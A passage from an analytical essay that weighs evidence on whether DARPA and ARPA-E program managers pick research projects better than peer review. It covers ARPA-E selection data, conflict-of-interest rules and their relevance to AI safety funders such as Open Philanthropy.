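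Most of the people who describe DARPA from the inside have some stake in its reputation. Former managers told Piore and colleagues that the job was a high point of their careers. Elliott is working with Reinhardt on a program to train people for similar jobs, and he borrowed his way of thinking about failure from Russell, a friend. Elliott and Russell are both more critical than one might expect. But because some of these people know or work with one another, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of strangers would be.

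Interviews also have the main weakness of the histories: they can show how managers spend their time, but not whether their work improves the research. In her slides, Fuchs calls large-scale evaluation of cause and effect "elusive". In *Breakthroughs in science*, Owen-Smith describes a University of Michigan project in which researchers are studying whether ways of funding research, including DARPA's, are related to how disruptive the resulting science is.

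As a simpler step, Russell suggests that an ARPA could ask its managers to predict each program's chance of success before it starts, compare the predictions with the results, and study what went right and wrong. The agency would then learn whether its managers can tell good risks from bad ones, and whether it is taking the risks it claims to take. He expects secrecy and staff turnover to make this difficult at government agencies, and an agency that publishes its failures invites criticism. A private foundation has fewer of these problems and could start keeping such records with its next grant.

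## Selection data from ARPA-E

ARPA-E, the energy department's agency modeled on DARPA, has outside experts score proposals but lets its program directors ignore the scores. Its records can therefore be used to compare an individual's choices with a panel's on the same proposals. DARPA's records can't, because DARPA doesn't have outside experts score proposals.

Applicants to ARPA-E start with a short concept paper. *ARPA-E's Internal Operations*, a chapter of a 2017 assessment by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reports 10,227 concept papers. ARPA-E encouraged full proposals for 19 percent of them. Experts from universities, companies and government rate each full proposal from 1 to 5 on its likely impact, technical merit, team qualifications and management plan. Applicants can reply to the reviewers' comments. The program director reads all of this and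 recommends which proposals to fund.

ARPA-E's director makes the formal decision, but staff say the vast majority of decisions follow the program director's recommendation. The National Academies explain that Congress deliberately gave program directors discretion over what to recommend in the law that created the agency, rather than binding them to reviewers' scores.

ARPA-E's records show which projects its program directors chose and allow a reasonable guess at which ones peer review would have chosen. Goldstein and Kearney (2024) used these records in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, which they describe as the first quantitative study of individual discretion in choosing research.

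### How many proposals the directors promoted

Goldstein and Kearney collected the scores during two visits to the agency and removed the applicants' names before taking the data away. They excluded ARPA-E's "open" calls, which accept ideas from any area of energy technology, because several program directors choose those projects together. That left 1,216 proposals submitted to 33 programs between 2009 and 2015. The proposals averaged $2.8 million in requested funding and three reviews each. ARPA-E selected 31 percent of them.

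They then drew a hypothetical cutoff for each program. If a program selected 20 proposals, the cutoff was the 20th highest average score. A proposal is "promoted" if the director selected it from below the cutoff. A funder who ranked proposals only by score would have rejected it.

One of the programs, BEEST, was for electric car batteries. In 2010 ARPA-E asked for batteries that would cost no more than $250 per kilowatt-hour of storage, when lithium-ion systems typically cost $800 to $1,200. It received 74 full proposals and funded nine. A funded proposal counts as promoted if its average score ranked tenth or lower, since it would not have been funded on score alone. The director chose proposals from across the whole range of scores, including many promoted ones.

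"Promoted" only means that the director departed from the ranking, so the number of promoted proposals is weak evidence of boldness until we compare it with what chance would produce. If the director had picked nine of the 74 proposals at random, we would expect only about one of them to come from the top nine, and the other eight would count as promoted.

Across all the programs, 165 selected projects had finished by the end of 2015, and they cost ARPA-E $393 million. Based on average score, 55 percent of them were promoted, compared with about 69 percent expected under random selection. So the directors overrode the ranking about half the time, but agreed with reviewers more often than they would have by chance. This isn't surprising, since ARPA-E recruits its directors from the same research community as its reviewers.

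The National Academies committee used a similar method and got 49 percent. It found that the share varied from about 30 percent in some programs to 91 percent in others, and suggested that some directors may use their discretion more than others. Differences in selection rates can also explain at least part of this variation. Programs selected from 10 to 70 percent of their full proposals, and a program that funds most of its proposals has few low-scoring ones left to promote.

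### Looking for one enthusiastic reviewer

Ranking by average score is only one way to turn reviews into a decision. Suppose a program can fund two of these four invented proposals, each with three reviewers:

| Proposal | Scores | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 4, 4, 3 | 3.7 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 5, 3, 2 | 3.3 | 5 | 2 |
| D | 5, 4, 1 | 3.3 | 5 | 1 |

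A funder who ranks by average score picks A and B, as does one who ranks by lowest score to avoid anything a reviewer dislikes. But a funder who wants at least one enthusiastic reviewer picks C and D, even though one reviewer gave D the worst possible score.

If a director instead picks A and D, D is promoted under the first two rankings, and A is promoted under the third, even though every reviewer liked it. Goldstein and Kearney therefore report results for all three rankings. Of the finished projects, 52 percent were promoted by lowest score and 47 percent by highest score. Only 28 percent were promoted on all three rankings, and a score-based funder would have been least likely to support these projects.

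The directors didn't follow any of the three rankings. Goldstein and Kearney compared proposals within the same program and estimated that one extra point of average score raised the chance of selection by 19 percentage points. If the directors had ranked proposals by average score, the increase would have been 47 percentage points. The estimated increase was 17 percentage points for an extra point on the highest score and 8 for an extra point on the lowest. Average score and differences between programs together explained only 13 percent of the variation in which proposals the directors picked.

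The directors also seemed to like proposals that divided the reviewers. Goldstein and Kearney measured disagreement by the standard deviation, which describes how far a proposal's scores typically lie from their average. By itself, disagreement made no clear difference. But among proposals with the same average, an extra point of standard deviation raised the chance of selection by about 14 percentage points. (A whole point is a lot, since the average proposal's standard deviation was 0.74.)

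This result is fragile. When Goldstein and Kearney dropped proposals with fewer than three reviews, the effect of disagreement was no longer statistically significant. With only two reviews, the standard deviation measures the gap between two people, and one unusually harsh reviewer can make it large.

Their evidence about enthusiastic reviewers is firmer. When they considered the highest and lowest scores together, a higher top score still made selection more likely, while the lowest score made almost no difference. This pattern held when they also accounted for the middle score, and it grew stronger when they dropped proposals with few reviews. So the directors mostly followed the majority of reviewers, but they gave extra weight to an enthusiastic reviewer and weren't deterred by a critical one.

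Several of the nine current and former staff whom Goldstein and Kearney interviewed said they ignored the scores and read the comments. Directors also discounted reviewers who were commenting outside their field or who were always harsh. They saw the applicants' replies too, which are not in the data. Directors may have been responding to any of these things rather than looking for a single score of 5, and the scores may just have correlated with what they were responding to.

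A director may also pass over a high-scoring proposal to avoid funding the same idea twice. The battery director backed new electrode materials, new ways of manufacturing, and designs without lithium. A director who already has two strong projects on electrodes might turn down a third and take a lower-scoring one on manufacturing. This is sensible, and a reviewer who reads only a few proposals can't do it. But it means that some promoted proposals were chosen to fill a gap, rather than as bold bets on ideas the experts had underrated.

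Goldstein and Kearney also searched the reviews for 15 words, such as "risky", "novel" and "unproven". Only "creative" predicted selection after they controlled for the average score. If one reviewer in three called a proposal creative, its chance of selection rose by about 13 percentage points. They take this as a sign that directors favor creative ideas. They may be right, but the word appeared in only 2 percent of reviews, and testing 15 words gives roughly a one in ten chance of finding at least one result this strong by luck.

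Reviewers' ratings of technical merit and impact were connected with selection, but their ratings of the team's qualifications had little or no connection with it. The directors may have preferred to judge the teams themselves, or they may have cared more about the idea.

### Whether promoted projects did worse

If directors were promoting bad proposals, we would expect the promoted projects to produce less. Goldstein and Kearney checked whether each of the 165 finished projects led to a scientific paper, a patent application, or what they call market engagement, which includes private investment, a new company or a product on sale. They adjusted for the size of the award, the program and the type of organization. Of the finished projects, 45 percent had produced a paper, 42 percent a patent application and 32 percent some market engagement.

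The study found no clear difference in outcomes between promoted projects and the rest. When projects were classified by average score, promoted ones were about 5 percentage points less likely to have produced a paper, and about 3 points more likely to have produced a patent application or market engagement. These differences are all well within the margin of error.

The margins of error are wide, though. For market engagement, the estimate is compatible with promoted projects doing anywhere from 14 percentage points worse than the others to 20 points better. Only 32 percent of projects had any market engagement, so a 14-point drop would be serious. The study rules out a much larger drop, but it doesn't establish that the two groups did equally well.

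Goldstein and Kearney ran 15 such comparisons, and the promoted projects did worse in two. Projects whose lowest reviewer score was low were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application and 11 percentage points less likely to produce anything at all. With 15 comparisons, one or two results like these could easily be due to chance, but they are still a reason for directors to read the harshest review carefully before dismissing it.

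Even if the low-scoring and high-scoring projects did perform equally well, this would be evidence of the directors' good judgment only if reviewers' scores predict results. In that case, the directors must have found something in the low-scoring proposals that made up for their scores. If the scores had no connection with results, low-scoring projects would do as well as high-scoring ones even if a director picked them at random.

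Goldstein and Kearney found no consistent connection between reviewers' scores and results among the funded projects. But a director presumably wants a stronger reason to fund a proposal that reviewers disliked, so the low-scoring proposals that were funded were probably better than low-scoring proposals in general. We therefore can't judge how good the scores were from the funded projects alone.

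The best comparison would be between promoted projects and the high-scoring proposals they displaced, which Goldstein and Kearney call "demoted". ARPA-E didn't fund the demoted proposals, so the data include no results for them. Goldstein and Kearney acknowledge that ARPA-E's projects may have done better than, worse than or the same as the alternatives would have.

The data also end far too early to show breakthroughs. The oldest projects had started only six years before, and energy technologies take decades to reach wide use. Goldstein and Kearney suggest that promoted projects may eventually produce both more failures and a few very large successes. A hits-based funder would hope for this pattern, but a count of papers and patent applications can't detect it.

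More time might not help much either. Suppose that 1 in 100 ordinary projects transforms its field, and that promoted projects do so twice as often. In a sample of this size, we would expect about two such successes among the promoted projects and one among the others. Even after waiting 30 years, a directors' committee could not tell that difference from luck.

The weak version of the argument from DARPA is that a well-chosen expert will fund more of the rare, very valuable grants than a committee would. ARPA-E's records support part of this claim, since experts there used their discretion to pick some proposals that a ranking would have rejected, particularly ones that at least one reviewer strongly supported. We don't know whether the very valuable grants are among these proposals. The ARPA-E directors also had several expert reviews when they decided, so their record is weak evidence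 about a grantmaker who decides without any.

### Changing and ending projects

ARPA-E's program directors can change or end a project while it runs, which lets them correct their earlier choices. Every quarter they rate each project green, yellow or red. A red rating means the team has missed an important milestone and may not recover. According to the National Academies, 55 percent of the ratings were green, 38 percent yellow and 7 percent red.

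A red rating does not automatically end a project. About a third of projects with a red rating had improved to yellow or green by the next quarter, and some that were red for several quarters in a row recovered and ran to the end. A strict rule to stop projects after two red quarters would have ended these too, even though the cause of the red ratings may have been temporary, such as a lead researcher being ill for a few months.

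The committee reports that ARPA-E ended 25 of 440 completed projects early, or about 6 percent. Elsewhere in the same chapter it counts only 234 completed projects, which would make the share 11 percent. Either way, early endings are uncommon, as Benjamin Reinhardt estimated they are at DARPA. ARPA-E changes projects much more often than it ends them. At least 45 percent of projects had a milestone added or removed, and the average project got an extra $200,000 and six more months. In some programs, however, ARPA-E can end projects quickly, as when it cancelled two of the 14 projects in a program on new semiconductor materials within two years.

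Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold ‘em*, studied these changes using the agency's internal data. They found that directors changed timelines more than anything else, and reacted more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that had their time or funding cut were less likely to produce papers, patents or other early results than uncut projects of a similar final size. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that a funder can take more risks at the start if it manages projects actively afterwards.

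This conclusion is plausible, and it fits the view of Azoulay and colleagues that the parts of the ARPA model work best together. But the projects that lost time or money could have produced less either because the directors correctly spotted the weak ones or because the cuts weakened them. A team that loses its last six months may not write the paper it had planned for that time. To separate these explanations, ARPA-E would have to let some failing projects continue and see what happened.

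About 70 percent of ARPA-E projects changed program director at least once, so the director who picks a project is often not the one who decides whether to end it. The National Academies committee found that projects that changed directors were no more likely than others to end early or finish with a red rating, and were somewhat more likely to lead to a patent application. DARPA's Strategic Computing program suffered badly from such changes, but most ARPA-E projects last only two or three years and already have a team, a budget and milestones when the new director arrives.

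### The National Academies' assessment

Most of these numbers come from work done for the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), which Congress required. *National Academies Report Affirms ARPA-E's Early Progress* (Ambrose, 2017) pointed out that the assessment appeared at a critical time for the agency's budget. President Trump repeatedly proposed eliminating ARPA-E, though Congress kept increasing its funding.

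The committee found no signs that ARPA-E was failing. It recommended that the agency keep giving its program directors wide authority, and warned that pressure for quick successes could do harm. It also said it was too early for strong conclusions, and it did not compare the agency's benefits with its costs.

The committee's summary, however, overstates the evidence on discretion. In it, the committee claims "strong and consistent evidence" that ARPA-E's projects could produce results at least as good as those of projects chosen with less discretion. But in the chapter on the agency's operations, the committee says only that it had so far seen no evidence that discretion led to worse results, and that the sample of finished projects was too small for a regression analysis. A lack of evidence from a small sample is not strong evidence, particularly when nobody had observed the projects that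 less discretion would have produced.

The committee also compared ARPA-E with the Department of Energy's Office of Science, which funds basic research, and its Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy (EERE), which funds more applied work. The National Academies reported that 13 percent of ARPA-E awards had led to a patent, compared with 5 percent at EERE and 2 percent at the Office of Science. ARPA-E spent $8.2 million per patent, EERE $28.4 million and the Office of Science $18.1 million. ARPA-E's projects were also more likely to produce a paper, though its advantage over the Office of Science disappeared once the analysis controlled for award size and length.

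This is a good record for a new agency. But ARPA-E differs from these offices in its mission, in how closely it manages projects, and in the help it gives teams in reaching a market, so we can't tell from the comparison how much its way of choosing projects contributed. Arati Prabhakar, then DARPA's director, told the committee that an agency seeking transformative innovation has "no viable metrics for judging success". The committee used patents and papers anyway, since it had little else, and urged ARPA-E to start tracking its teams for at least ten years after their funding ends.

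The people who produced this evidence were closely connected. Goldstein and Kearney were consultants to the committee, and their selection study grew out of that work. Pierre Azoulay and Erica Fuchs, who later wrote with them about the ARPA model, were committee members. In the subtitle of their 2017 think tank report, *ARPA-E*, Hart and Kearney called the agency a "versatile catalyst" for energy innovation. By 2024 Kearney was an investor at The Engine Ventures, which backs some companies that have ARPA-E funding, as the selection study discloses.

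The numbers may still be right, and Goldstein and Kearney are open about most of the weaknesses in their data. But the 2017 assessment, the selection study and the research on ending projects share authors and rely on the same agency's records, so they should count as roughly one source of evidence.

### What became of the companies

A later study followed some ARPA-E-funded companies for much longer. *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E* (Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, 2020) compared 25 startups that won ARPA-E awards in 2010 with more than 1,200 other young clean technology companies. Some of those had applied to ARPA-E without success, some had received EERE funding, and most had done neither.

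After 2010, the ARPA-E startups filed successful patent applications at about twice the rate of similar companies, even after the researchers controlled for earlier patents and investment. They were no more likely to survive, go public or be acquired, and they did not clearly raise more venture capital. With only 25 ARPA-E startups, the study could easily have missed a real advantage. The venture capital estimate is consistent with their raising anywhere from 30 percent less than similar companies to five times as much.

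This study includes some rejected applicants, which the selection study couldn't follow. They raised venture capital at roughly a tenth the rate of similar companies that hadn't applied, and they were less likely to survive. At first sight, this suggests that ARPA-E's directors can tell good companies from bad ones.

Goldstein and colleagues couldn't establish that ARPA-E had picked better companies, because the award itself may have helped the winners. More than half of the winners also already had venture capital when they applied, compared with 18 percent of the rejected companies. The researchers adjusted for this, but investors may have known things about those companies that don't appear in the data. The sample of rejected companies may also be skewed, because ARPA-E published the names only of applicants who agreed to appear on a list meant to help them make useful connections. Companies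 struggling to find money elsewhere may have been keener to appear on it.

Even if good selection explained the whole difference, reviewers might deserve some of the credit, since directors tended to pick proposals with higher scores. The study compares winners with losers and does not compare promoted proposals with demoted ones.

Former ARPA-E officials objected that the study measured the wrong things, according to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone* (2020). Arunava Majumdar, the agency's first director, said its job was to do research that might lead to new industries, not to create businesses. An ARPA-E spokesperson complained that the study left out companies that grew out of university projects, such as the battery company QuantumScape, which was about to go public at an expected value of $3.3 billion. Goldstein replied that she had counted only companies that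 existed when they won their awards, so that she could compare like with like.

David Danielson, ARPA-E's first program director, thought the agency should be judged by its rare large winners. He named QuantumScape and two other companies, together worth $8.5 billion, or about two and a half times what ARPA-E had spent in total. He likened this to a 19 percent annual return for taxpayers. The comparison is too generous, because the companies belong to their shareholders and private investors also paid to build them. At the time, Danielson worked for an investment firm that owned part of QuantumScape and had backed nine other ARPA-E startups.

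Still, he was counting the right kind of thing for a funder that expects a few successes to produce most of its value. To connect those successes with discretion, someone would have to look up how reviewers scored the original proposals. If the three winners ranked near the top, peer review would have funded them too. If they were chosen over proposals with better scores, they would be the best evidence yet for letting one person overrule a panel.

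## Funding people the manager already knows

A program manager who used to work at a company knows which of its teams deliver and which only write good proposals. This is one of the better reasons to let an individual choose whom to fund. But the manager may also have friends at the company, or hope to go back there, and a funder can't easily tell which of these influenced a decision.

In *DARPA's Role in Financing Innovation*, Ebrahimi, Musacchio and Nandy (2025) used DARPA's payment records to examine whether managers favor organizations they come from, and whether those organizations deserve the preference. The paper is a preliminary draft from September 2025. Ebrahimi still listed it as a working paper that December, and no newer version seems to be public.

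They took three possible explanations from research on bank lending, where loan officers also know some applicants better than others:

- **Private information:** the manager knows from working at an organization what it can do in a particular field, and outsiders can't see this.
- **Cherry-picking:** the manager picks organizations with strong records, which anyone at DARPA could look up.
- **Cronyism:** the manager picks a former employer because of the relationship, even if it will do worse work.

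Managers' former employers should do no better than other grantees with equally good records if managers only cherry-pick, and worse if managers only help their friends.

### Who counts as connected

Ebrahimi and colleagues obtained records of DARPA's payments from 2012 to 2019 through freedom of information requests and collected the managers' biographies from LinkedIn and other websites. This gave them 8,139 observations, each covering the money one grantee received for one project under one manager in one year. They call a grantee "connected" if the manager used to work or study there.

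Their example is Kitware, a private company that had several DARPA projects. It was not connected in 2013. In 2018 it began a project under a manager who had worked there from 2007 to 2017, so it was connected on that project. But every project Kitware started after 2018 also counts as connected, whoever managed it.

The label "connected" is hard to interpret because it partly reflects how large an organization is and how often DARPA funds it. A big organization has more former employees who might become DARPA managers, and one with many DARPA projects is more likely to work with one of them. From 2012 to 2016, the data include 127 connected grantees and 1,372 unconnected ones, yet the connected grantees account for 37 percent of all observations.

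### More money

Among grantees under the same manager, connected ones received about 28 percent more money per year than unconnected ones, after adjusting for the year and the type of research. The difference hardly changed when Ebrahimi and colleagues also adjusted for earlier patents, citations to those patents, and whether the grantee had received DARPA money before. It fell to 15 to 21 percent in the part of the data where they could match patents to projects by industry.

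The 28 percent refers to the size of payments. Because the data include only funded applicants, they can't show whether connected applicants were more likely to win funding, which is where one would most expect favoritism.

The average also combines very different results for different types of grantee. In the calculation that compares grantees only with others of the same type, connected private companies got nearly two-thirds more than unconnected ones. Connected public companies got about 30 percent less than unconnected ones, and there was no clear difference among universities and nonprofits.

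### More patents, but how many more?

Connected grantees later applied for about three times as many patents as unconnected ones. Most of this gap reflects differences in the kind of organization receiving the grant. After adjusting for past record, Ebrahimi and colleagues found that connected grantees' later patents drew 36 to 61 percent more citations, compared with almost four times as many before the adjustment. They write that the adjustment made little difference, but their table contradicts this. The table also repeats the citation results where the patent-count results should be.

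Those figures count all of an organization's patents, including ones that have nothing to do with DARPA. To get closer to the funded work, Ebrahimi and colleagues took the 4,478 observations with a known industry code and counted only patents that probably belonged to the same industry. In the three years after a payment, connected grantees applied for roughly 5 to 10 percent more of these patents than unconnected grantees with similar records. Citations were 10 to 16 percent higher. (The draft reports much bigger gains over a longer period, but the average in that table is higher than its own patent counts allow, so it probably includes unrelated patents.)

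Even the smaller gains may not come from DARPA projects, because an industry code is a crude way to link a patent to a project. The open call from DARPA's Defense Sciences Office covers topics from new materials to quantum computing but lists only four codes. One of them applies to nearly all research in the physical, engineering and life sciences. If a company with that code patented a laser it developed with its own money, the patent might count as a result of its DARPA robotics project.

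The connected grantees also had more money. If they got 15 to 21 percent more and produced 5 to 10 percent more patents, DARPA may have received fewer patents per dollar from them. These percentages are rough, since at least half the observations have no relevant patents, but they aren't evidence that the extra money went where it would do the most good.

The gain in patents was largest among private companies, at roughly a third. Ebrahimi and colleagues think this supports the private-information explanation, because private companies disclose the least and a former employee's knowledge should be most useful there. That is plausible, but favoritism would also be hardest to detect at these companies. Universities and nonprofits showed no clear gain, and they are the closest match in the data to the groups AI safety philanthropists usually fund.

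Some DARPA research leads to secret military technology that does not appear in patents, so Ebrahimi and colleagues also looked at later defense contracts. Connected grantees won up to 26 percent more contracts in the same industry, but they did not win more money after adjusting for past contracts.

### The placebo test

Perhaps connected organizations are good at research in ways that the adjustments miss. To check, Ebrahimi and colleagues looked at projects that an organization was already running under one manager when it became connected to another. Kitware had one such project, from 2015 to 2018. If Kitware were just a strong company, the 2015 project should do well too, but if its former employee knew what Kitware could do on one particular project, only that one should do well.

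Grantees did not do clearly better than others on these "placebo" projects. The test is too weak to support Ebrahimi and colleagues' conclusion that managers weren't simply choosing good innovators. When they count all patents, they credit each of Kitware's projects with the same later patents, so the count can't show that one project went better than the other. In the smaller group with industry codes, the estimate is compatible with anything from a third fewer patents to three times as many.

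### The 20 largest recipients

For each year, Ebrahimi and colleagues also separated the 20 organizations that had received the most DARPA money up to then. Thirty organizations made this list at least once, and together they received about 52 percent of the money. Raytheon BBN, the successor to the firm that built the ARPANET, received the most, $883 million.

The extra funding went mainly to the largest recipient organizations. Those with a connection to the program manager got 19 to 25 percent more, while other connected grantees got no clear funding advantage. But the gain in patents was larger for these other connected grantees, at 14 to 18 percent, compared with 4 to 7 percent for the largest recipients.

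Ebrahimi and colleagues had said that this pattern would imply "problematic capture", meaning that big recipients attract money for reasons other than the quality of their work. They found the pattern, but instead emphasize that connections are associated with better results outside the top 20. Their calculation can't really settle the matter, because it doesn't separate the effect of being connected from the effect of being large.

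### What better results can't rule out

Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that managers' knowledge outweighs any bias. Their data are evidence against the crudest kind of cronyism, in which managers regularly fund former employers that do bad work, but managers could still favor friends who do good work.

Suppose a manager's average grantee produces six patents, the manager's former employer would produce eight, and a stranger who also applied would produce ten. If the manager funds the former employer out of loyalty, that grantee still beats the average, and the result would count in the study as evidence that the manager had private information. To detect the favoritism, researchers would need to know how many patents the rejected stranger would have produced.

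An average can also hide bad awards among good ones. If eight out of ten connected grantees are excellent choices and two are favors, the group may still do better than everyone else. In the abstract of a companion paper, listed in *Mah Ebrahimi CV*, the three researchers describe their work on these data as "a foundation for causal analysis", which is fairer than the draft's own conclusion. The draft's exact numbers also need more checking before anyone relies on them, since two of its tables imply different totals for DARPA's payments, about $11 billion and $15 billion.

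### Safeguards at DARPA and ARPA-E

DARPA's main safeguard against conflicts of interest is to give the decision to someone else. Under its 2024 rules for choosing proposals, everyone who takes part in a review must fill in a conflict-of-interest form, which the agency's lawyers check. A person's financial interests include those of a spouse, a minor child, and any organization that employs the person or has them on its board. If a manager has a conflict over one proposal, a delegate reviews it, and the manager may review the rest with the office director's permission. An office director with a conflict also needs a delegate.

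ARPA-E does much the same. When a program director has a conflict of interest with a proposal, another director coordinates the review and manages the project if ARPA-E selects it, according to Goldstein and Kearney. Reassigning the project matters because a manager can also favor a friend after the award, by adding money or relaxing a milestone.

DARPA's program managers get a lot of help from consulting firms, so the agency also forbids a company from being a support contractor and a research contractor at the same time (DARPA, 2022).

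The rules on former employers are weaker. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's Ethics Program Met Federal Government Standards* (2013), government employees must stay out of matters involving a former employer for one year after leaving it, unless a superior authorizes them to take part. Managers usually stay for several years, so most can fund a former employer during much of their term. The connected awards in the study by Ebrahimi and colleagues are therefore mostly to be expected under these rules, and don't suggest that managers broke them.

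Friendship is harder to regulate because it isn't a financial interest. Employees must consider whether a reasonable person would question their impartiality, and DARPA relies on them to raise the problem. The Defense Department's inspector general checked the files of 40 of DARPA's 204 senior employees. In nine cases, a supervisor had ruled on an apparent conflict, replacing the employee in five and letting the employee take part in the other four on the grounds that the government's interest outweighed the concern.

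The inspector general did this work because of complaints from the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a campaign group. POGO's *Pentagon Watchdog Should Investigate DARPA Conflicts* (2011) cited reported comments by Kaigham Gabriel, then one of DARPA's leaders, that the agency had reinterpreted its conflict rules to make them more "realistic". The inspector general found one such change. Until 2010, people on loan to DARPA had to avoid all work involving their home institution. After that, they only had to avoid programs that paid it and decisions that affected it.

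POGO also alleged that people moved back and forth between one DARPA office and BAE Systems, a large defense contractor, and that BAE won too many contracts as a result. Of the eight people POGO named, seven had worked for BAE or a company BAE bought, and two went to BAE after DARPA. DARPA had authorized three of them to take part in matters involving BAE despite an apparent conflict of interest. The inspector general concluded that DARPA had followed the rules and that these people had not exerted undue influence.

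But the inspector general never checked whether BAE had won a disproportionate share of contracts, reasoning that this was unnecessary because the audit had found no sign of bias. This would have been one of the better ways to look for bias. In the later data that Ebrahimi and colleagues used, BAE was DARPA's fourth-largest recipient, with $488 million, though that alone is not evidence of wrongdoing.

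POGO reports that a later audit by the same office found that staff had not consistently followed the review and contracting rules before making 35 of 36 awards. For example, they had failed to prepare evaluation reports. These reports matter a great deal at an agency where managers can overrule reviewers, because they let someone else check why a proposal won.

DARPA's leaders also need oversight. In 2014 the inspector general found that Regina Dugan, a former director, had broken ethics rules. The Project On Government Oversight complained that the case had in effect ended with "no harm, no foul", according to Government Executive's *Former DARPA Chief Broke Ethics Rules, Watchdog Finds* (2014).

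Secrecy also makes fair decisions look suspicious. RPI's undated slide *Common Misunderstanding* describes researchers who see the same people repeatedly win DARPA money and assume that the awards must be "wired". The slide's more innocent explanation is that proven teams lower the risk of failure, but it attributes the continuing suspicion to the closed review process. DARPA's current rules partly address this problem. Managers must explain why they discourage an abstract, and the agency holds informal feedback sessions.

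### The same problem in AI safety philanthropy

Karnofsky saw this danger in his own people-based approach, and his answer was for staff to disclose their ties and look for opposing views.

In 2017, Open Philanthropy granted $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit with which it had close personal ties. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisors and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

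These ties may have been useful. Someone who lives with two of a laboratory's researchers probably knows more about its attitude to safety than a reviewer could learn from a proposal. The board seat was also meant to give Open Philanthropy some influence over OpenAI. But the same ties would make it hard for anyone to judge the laboratory impartially. The disclosure let outsiders take this into account, though only after the decision.

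At DARPA, a manager with these ties would have had to consider whether a reasonable person would doubt his impartiality, and a superior could have replaced him. Once he joined OpenAI's board, he could not have reviewed its next proposal. But Karnofsky was one of the two people who approved all of Open Philanthropy's grants, so he had no superior on the staff to hand the decision to.

| Safeguard at DARPA or ARPA-E | Counterpart at Open Philanthropy in 2016 and 2017 |
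|---|---|
| Staff must report conflicts | Yes, and it published the ties behind the OpenAI grant |
| Someone else takes over a conflicted decision | Not in Karnofsky's account, which asks for disclosure and opposing views |
| A superior approves the manager's choice | Yes for program officers, but not for Karnofsky and Tuna themselves |
| Limits on working for a grantee afterwards | No legal counterpart, since the federal rules cover government employees |
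| A government inspector general and public records requests | No |

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, may have tightened its rules since then, and other AI safety funders may have stricter ones. Based on the table, a funder that cites DARPA as a precedent should first check who makes the decision after a conflict is disclosed. Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to copy, but on its own it leaves the decision with the person who has the conflict. DARPA and ARPA-E treat disclosure as the first step towards giving that decision to someone else.

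A foundation with several grantmakers could do the same with little extra work. The person who knows the applicant could write down what they know, and a colleague could decide. The colleague would have most of the private information, and much of the temptation to favor the applicant would be removed. This would be harder in regranting, where one person decides alone, so the organization that provides the budget would have to find someone else to make the decision.

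The lack of outside scrutiny is harder to fix. Ebrahimi and colleagues could study DARPA's payments because the law lets the public request the agency's records. Private foundations don't have to answer such requests, so outsiders can run a similar test on an AI safety funder only if it chooses to publish who decided each grant and how they knew the recipient.

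## Studies comparing discretion with peer review and researcher freedom

A DARPA program manager sets the research agenda, picks the projects and controls the work afterwards. Most funders divide these powers among staff, reviewers and researchers, though people who cite DARPA often treat them as a single power. A funder could copy one without the others, and evidence that one works well when an individual holds it is weak evidence about the other two.

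| Funder | Who sets the agenda | Who picks the projects | Who controls the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | Program manager | Program manager, if the office director agrees | Program manager |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH), main research grants | Mostly the researcher | Outside reviewers, with some exceptions by officials | Researcher |
| NSF, small exploratory grants | Researcher, usually after talking to an NSF manager | NSF manager | Researcher |
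| Howard Hughes Medical Institute | Researcher | Expert reviewers, who choose people instead of projects | Researcher |

### Staff who choose without a panel

From 1990 to 2006, NSF let its managers make small grants on their own judgment, without outside review. The grants could be up to $200,000 at first, though most were much smaller. A researcher would discuss an idea with a manager, then send in a proposal of a few pages. NSF accepted 76 percent of these proposals in 2005, more than three times the rate for reviewed ones, largely because managers had discouraged the weaker ideas beforehand.

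*Evaluating transformative research programmes* (Wagner and Alexander, 2013) assessed the 4,972 grants, which cost $284 million in total. NSF had hired the research company SRI International for the evaluation. The team interviewed 20 NSF managers, surveyed more than 4,000 grantees (80 percent replied) and looked at how often other scientists cited the work. The paper reports that more than 10 percent of the grants led to transformative results. For comparison, it cites a National Academies suggestion that about 3 percent of high-risk projects might do so.

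One success was an early grant for reading DNA by passing it through a tiny hole in a membrane. Nobody had proposed this in a refereed journal, and the work became a foundation for a new sequencing method. Another grant let a researcher test whether genes in honeybees' brains influence how the bees behave in the colony, at a time when few people thought bees were suitable for genetic research.

These are good examples, but the 10 percent figure is hard to believe. Wagner and Alexander don't explain how they counted the transformative projects, and they chose their case studies from projects that the grantee or the NSF manager had already described as promising. At one point they describe the successes as new fields of science, which would mean about 500 new fields for $284 million. They also had no control group, so nobody knows how many of the grants a panel would have made anyway. Only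 a quarter of the grantees said fear of a panel's reaction was an extremely important reason for applying this way.

Wagner and Alexander argue that a truly risky program would have had fewer successes, so NSF's managers must have been too cautious. By this reasoning, almost any result would support giving managers more freedom, because a high success rate would mean they should take more risks and a low one would mean they already do.

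Their evidence that managers used little of the freedom they had is firmer. NSF let managers spend up to 5 percent of its budget on these grants, but a 2001 review found that they spent about 0.6 percent. This fits what Piore and colleagues heard about NSF managers, who can overrule a panel but may seldom do so.

Advocates of discretion have relied heavily on this evaluation. The policy group FAS says it found the program "wildly effective", and a Good Science Project article draws on it to propose "Micro-ARPA" managers who would only make small, fast grants. The evaluation does support letting a manager pay for the first evidence and leave the larger decision to reviewers, much as DARPA's managers do with seedlings. Among grantees known to have followed up with a regular proposal, 73 percent had won a grant by the time of the survey. It would be a stretch to treat the evaluation as proof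 that individual managers choose better than panels.

By contrast, the economists Donna Ginther and Misty Heggeness found in a 2020 study of NIH postdoctoral fellowships that peer reviewers' scores predicted who would go on to an independent research career better than officials' discretion did. They could compare the two kinds of judgment because, after reviewers score the applicants, officials can pass over someone with a good score or fund someone with a worse one.

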